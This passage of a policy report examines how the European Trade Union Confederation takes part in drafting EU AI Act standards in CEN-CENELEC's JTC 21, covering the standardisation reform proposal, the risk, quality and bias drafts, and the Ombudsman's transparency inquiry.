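The proposal partly meets the ETUC's demand for duties on national bodies. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it strengthens the obligations of European and national organisations to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. That list does not name trade unions. They could count as civil society, but the ETUC asked for a clear reference so that unions would not have to rely on such general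 terms. EUbusiness does not report any guaranteed funding for unions or any change in who votes.

Another provision would require standards organisations to publish a list of all the stakeholders who take part in developing each standard, as the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ explains in *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026). The ETUC could then count how many people from software companies and how many from unions worked on a standard, instead of relying on anecdotes about tobacco and cabin air.

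In November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, also asked the Commission for more transparency in how AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission would also be able to send requests to standards organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The ETUC wanted this, provided that unions get a place in those organisations. Without that condition, the change could leave the ETUC worse off, because a specialised software consortium might work faster than JTC 21 but have no seat for unions. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe and expects open-source organisations to benefit significantly. Unlike the unions, these organisations already have technical communities that write specifications.

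Common specifications carry a similar risk. The proposal treats them as a "targeted fallback", as the ETUC asked. Since the Commission adopts them itself, the unions' influence depends on whom it consults. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) wants them used only in well-defined exceptional cases, with clearer safeguards for transparency and inclusiveness. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ adds that Omnibus IV, a separate EU legislative package, proposes a different procedure for them. Until lawmakers reconcile the two proposals, it will be unclear what rights unions would have if the Commission had to replace a late AI standard.

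The proposal would also let companies use interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is being prepared. The unions would lose little if those documents went through the same enquiry as a finished draft. Otherwise, a maker of hiring software could rely on a text that no union had been able to comment on, and companies would have built their products around that text by the time the full standard arrived.

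The European Parliament and the Council are at an early stage of examining the proposal. On 6 November, Sweden's government asked for comments on it in Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av Förslag till Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning om europeisk standardisering* (2026). Small firms are already lobbying for changes, even though the Commission presented the reform partly as a benefit to them. In October, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) carried a warning from the employers' organisation SMEunited that the proposal could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited and two other organisations called on 3 December for stronger representation.

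The unions also want participation to be cheaper and easier, and could find allies on funding and access among others who want the same. They have less time on AI, because the main standards supporting the AI Act's employment rules, which apply from December 2027, will probably go to a vote while the 2012 regulation is still in force.

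## What the unions have done in the AI standards committee

The ETUC comments on JTC 21's drafts through its AI task force and chairs the committee's Task Group Inclusiveness, which tries to involve people who don't usually help write standards.

The task force consists of trade unionists and specialists who read drafts and advise the union experts in the working groups. The ETUC reports that it met on 13 June 2025 to review the drafts on risk management and quality management, and then sent joint comments to Working Group 2, which writes both standards.

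The ETUC's comments are not public. Under the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC, working documents should stay within the participating bodies. The ETUC usually reports when it commented but not what it asked for, which makes it hard to judge what the unions have achieved. Their meetings and comments show that they had access to the process, but to show influence, the ETUC would have to point to a clause that changed because of the unions.

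Hairdressers' gloves are a good example of union involvement in standards outside AI. In 2018, unions and employers found that no glove on the market gave hairdressers the best possible protection. They started a standards project with glove manufacturers, and the ETUC helped coordinate it. The resulting standard was due out in September 2025. Employers and unions wanted the same thing in this case, which is less likely when the product is an AI system that ranks job applicants.

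### Risk management: prEN 18228

The European standard that supports Article 9 is prEN 18228 ("pr" means it is still a draft). One clause sets out requirements for the provider's risk management system, and another covers the process of managing risks.

JTC 21 is also writing a checklist of AI risks as a separate technical report. Such reports don't contain requirements, so the maker of a CV-screening tool could ignore an entry on career gaps and still conform to the standard. But the maker would struggle to argue that the risk was not reasonably foreseeable. Unions might find it easier to add an entry to the checklist than a requirement to the standard.

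CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* says that all high-risk systems, including those used at work, will need to show that they conform to prEN 18228. This is an overstatement, because the standard is voluntary, but the unions are right to give this draft priority.

The working group took about a year to get from the internal ballot to the public enquiry. In November 2025 it was still working through requests to reconsider earlier decisions on the text, according to the ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The enquiry ran until the end of July 2026. It is unclear how the national bodies voted and what the working group has changed since.

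### Quality management: EN 18286

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers to have written procedures for designing and testing their systems, managing data, monitoring the systems after sale and reporting serious incidents. EN 18286 describes a quality management system that meets these requirements. Providers of hiring tools check their own compliance, so their staff have to notice if the procedures don't specify who follows up complaints from rejected applicants.

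Companies could have saved work by using an existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, for Article 17. The European Commission judged it unsuitable, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. Management standards usually treat a risk as something that could keep an organisation from meeting its objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people. A biased ranking that never became public might pose little risk to the software company but would still harm the applicants. The decision was the Commission's, though the unions could welcome it.

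On 14 October 2025, Working Group 2 agreed unanimously on the draft, so no expert objected strongly enough to hold it up. Union experts may have got much of what they wanted, or they may have decided that the remaining points weren't worth contesting.

The public enquiry on EN 18286 closed on 22 January 2026, and a Formal Vote followed. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the standard as published. In February 2026 the Commission had not listed any standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal, and it is unclear whether it has listed EN 18286 since.

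### Bias: prEN 18283

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, comes closest to addressing how large a gap a provider may leave between men's and women's shortlisting rates. It defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and reducing bias in AI systems. The Commission requested it to support the Act's rules on data and data governance. That may limit its legal effect, because the presumption of conformity can't extend beyond those rules, even if the standard also covers bias in models.

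JTC 21 circulated a working draft in March 2026. In the five-week consultation, the ETUC proposed additional guidance on reducing bias, though it has revealed only a little of what it asked for.

To claim conformity with a standard, a company must meet its requirements but may ignore its guidance. A requirement to compare shortlisting rates would therefore apply to every provider that claims to follow the standard, while guidance on narrowing the gap in those rates would mostly help providers that already want to narrow it. If the ETUC meant "guidance" in this sense, its proposal was fairly modest, and the committee could accept it without much cost to industry.

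The draft is late. JTC 21 had planned a ballot for August 2025, but by November it was hoping for a working draft in December. In July 2026 the standard was still under development.

### Measures to speed up the work

Delays like this led the technical board of CEN and CENELEC to take exceptional measures in autumn 2025. The ETUC attended the committee's plenary in Copenhagen that November, where the Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

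The first measure probably helps the unions. On 30 September, the board postponed new projects outside the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through their public enquiries. Organisations with few experts therefore have fewer drafts to follow. The workload was already heavy for everyone. In March 2025, JTC 21 issued a health and safety paper with tips for experts under stress, according to the ETUC newsletter.

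In mid-October the board also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without a Formal Vote if the vote at the enquiry is positive. The ETUC cannot vote, but skipping the Formal Vote would remove its second opportunity to comment and attach an opinion. If the working group weakened a clause on testing after the enquiry because software companies found it too expensive, unions in the mirror committees could normally still ask their national bodies to reject the final text. Without a Formal Vote, they would have to hope that the Commission refuses to list it.

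The board also asked JTC 21 to form small drafting groups for six of the most delayed standards. The groups are made up of already active experts and finish a draft before the full working group sees it "for information and final comments". This favours organisations that can spare someone for long stretches. A union expert who follows three standards at once will probably see the text only after the group has made most of the choices. An expert who does get into a drafting group, though, may find it easier to persuade a few people than a large meeting.

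Some of the committee's experts raised concerns, and its chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of them. The unions have still had some later opportunities to comment, since EN 18286 went to a Formal Vote anyway and the bias draft had a five-week consultation.

### Task Group Inclusiveness

JTC 21 created the task group in January 2023 on the initiative of the ETUC and Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms. The ETUC has chaired it from the start. In spring 2025 Cezara Popovici of ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, joined the ETUC's Philippe Saint-Aubin as co-chair. The group meets monthly, and its active participants include some civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and the Commission.

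The Commission's 2023 request for AI standards requires CEN and CENELEC to facilitate appropriate representation and effective participation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First edition of the AI standardization 'Inclusiveness' Newsletter*. The group also helps them meet this requirement.

The task group can inform people, recruit them and suggest improvements to the process. It belongs to the committee's strategic advisory group, while other working groups draft the standards for the AI Act, so it can't make those groups accept a union's comment.

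Its main product is a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, for which the ETUC provides the secretariat. A union official in Portugal, for example, can learn from it that an enquiry is about to open and contact the national standards body in time. Because drafts are confidential until the enquiry, the newsletter reports the stage each has reached and refers readers to their national bodies for details.

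The group came closest to the drafting of standards in spring 2025. On 4 February it held a webinar on AI standards with the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, and more than 350 people took part. An invitation-only online workshop for civil society organisations from several countries followed on 22 April. The project editors of the risk management standard presented its structure, and the participants gave their views.

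The workshop took place some weeks before the internal ballot, when the editors could easily have changed the text. The ETUC had announced it as a chance to "contribute directly" to the standard. The ETUC's standardisation newsletter of May 2025 and inclusiveness newsletter of June describe the presentations, but not what the editors did with the suggestions.

### Who sits in JTC 21

JTC 21 does not publish its membership list. More than 160 people attended its plenary in Stavanger, Norway, in May 2025, in person or online, but that figure includes observers and is not broken down by employer.

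Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, published its own count, *Bias baked in*, in January 2025. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an unsigned article, reports that the study found 23 academics (16%) and 13 representatives of civil society (9%), which implies a sample of roughly 145 people. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so their employers have to be identified in some other way.

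Two months later, from 14 to 31 March, the task group surveyed the committee's experts about their nationality, gender, past experience and the interests they represent. It planned to compare the answers with attendance at plenaries to track changes over time. The full results are on the same login-only platform. According to the Commission's one-sentence summary, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The summary doesn't give the number of replies.

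Both counts could be right. Academics and civil society made up a quarter of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, so public authorities and independents would have to make up a little more than another quarter. But the "independent" category is doubtful, because self-employed consultants may have software companies as clients. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer. Neither published figure shows how many experts come from trade unions.

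Both sides of this argument have drawn on the ETUC. It gave Corporate Europe Observatory an interview for the study and called the findings "largely in line" with its own position. The Commission later used the survey by the ETUC's task group to answer the claim that industry dominates JTC 21. The Commission added that industry's central role is reasonable because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards.

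All four Annex III organisations follow the committee, but to different degrees. ANEC has experts in every working group, the ETUC has them in several, and the environmental organisation ECOS mainly monitors its work. Funding may partly explain the difference. ANEC receives on average €1.37 million a year in EU operating grants for its work on standards of all kinds, while the ETUC receives €366,000. But ECOS receives more than twice as much as the ETUC and does less on AI, so priorities also matter.

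SBS convenes Working Group 2, so it runs the meetings on risk and quality management. This gives one of the Annex III organisations a prominent position, but the small software firms that SBS represents may want lighter testing duties than unions do.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that the Commission should apply rules similar to those for its own expert groups, because harmonised standards form part of EU law. Under such rules, the Commission would have to publish meeting minutes and the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

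CEN and CENELEC replied that, under their rules, working documents are confidential but every draft is open to comment during the public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, and gave the ETUC's newsletter as an example.

The Commission had already told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing membership lists and minutes (European Commission (2025)). It said anyone interested could register with a national body and ask to take part. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it added that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal lists it, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected the expert-group rules, saying their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies,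 whose knowledge the committee needs.

That last point is a good reason not to copy the ban, but publishing the names of the experts' employers would exclude nobody. The Commission was also unhelpful when the group asked for minutes and affiliations. It replied that it did not receive minutes directly and had no documents showing affiliations, although several of its officials can log in to the platform where CEN and CENELEC keep the minutes.

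Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21, the AI standards committee, as observers without a vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission will use its own staff for the final check of the AI standards, instead of the HAS consultants whose role the ETUC wants to strengthen. Drafters have to take these officials seriously because the Commission can refuse to list a standard. For the unions, persuading the officials may therefore be more effective than submitting another comment to the working group.

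The Commission's checklist limits what the unions could achieve this way. Under the checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A union proposal that providers employ people with recruitment experience might not meet that condition.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho told the Commission in a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that important questions about transparency remained. The EU's top court had ruled on access to finished standards, but not on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

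Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The suggestions are not binding, and they come late for the unions' work on AI, since EN 18286 is finished and the public enquiry on prEN 18228 has closed.
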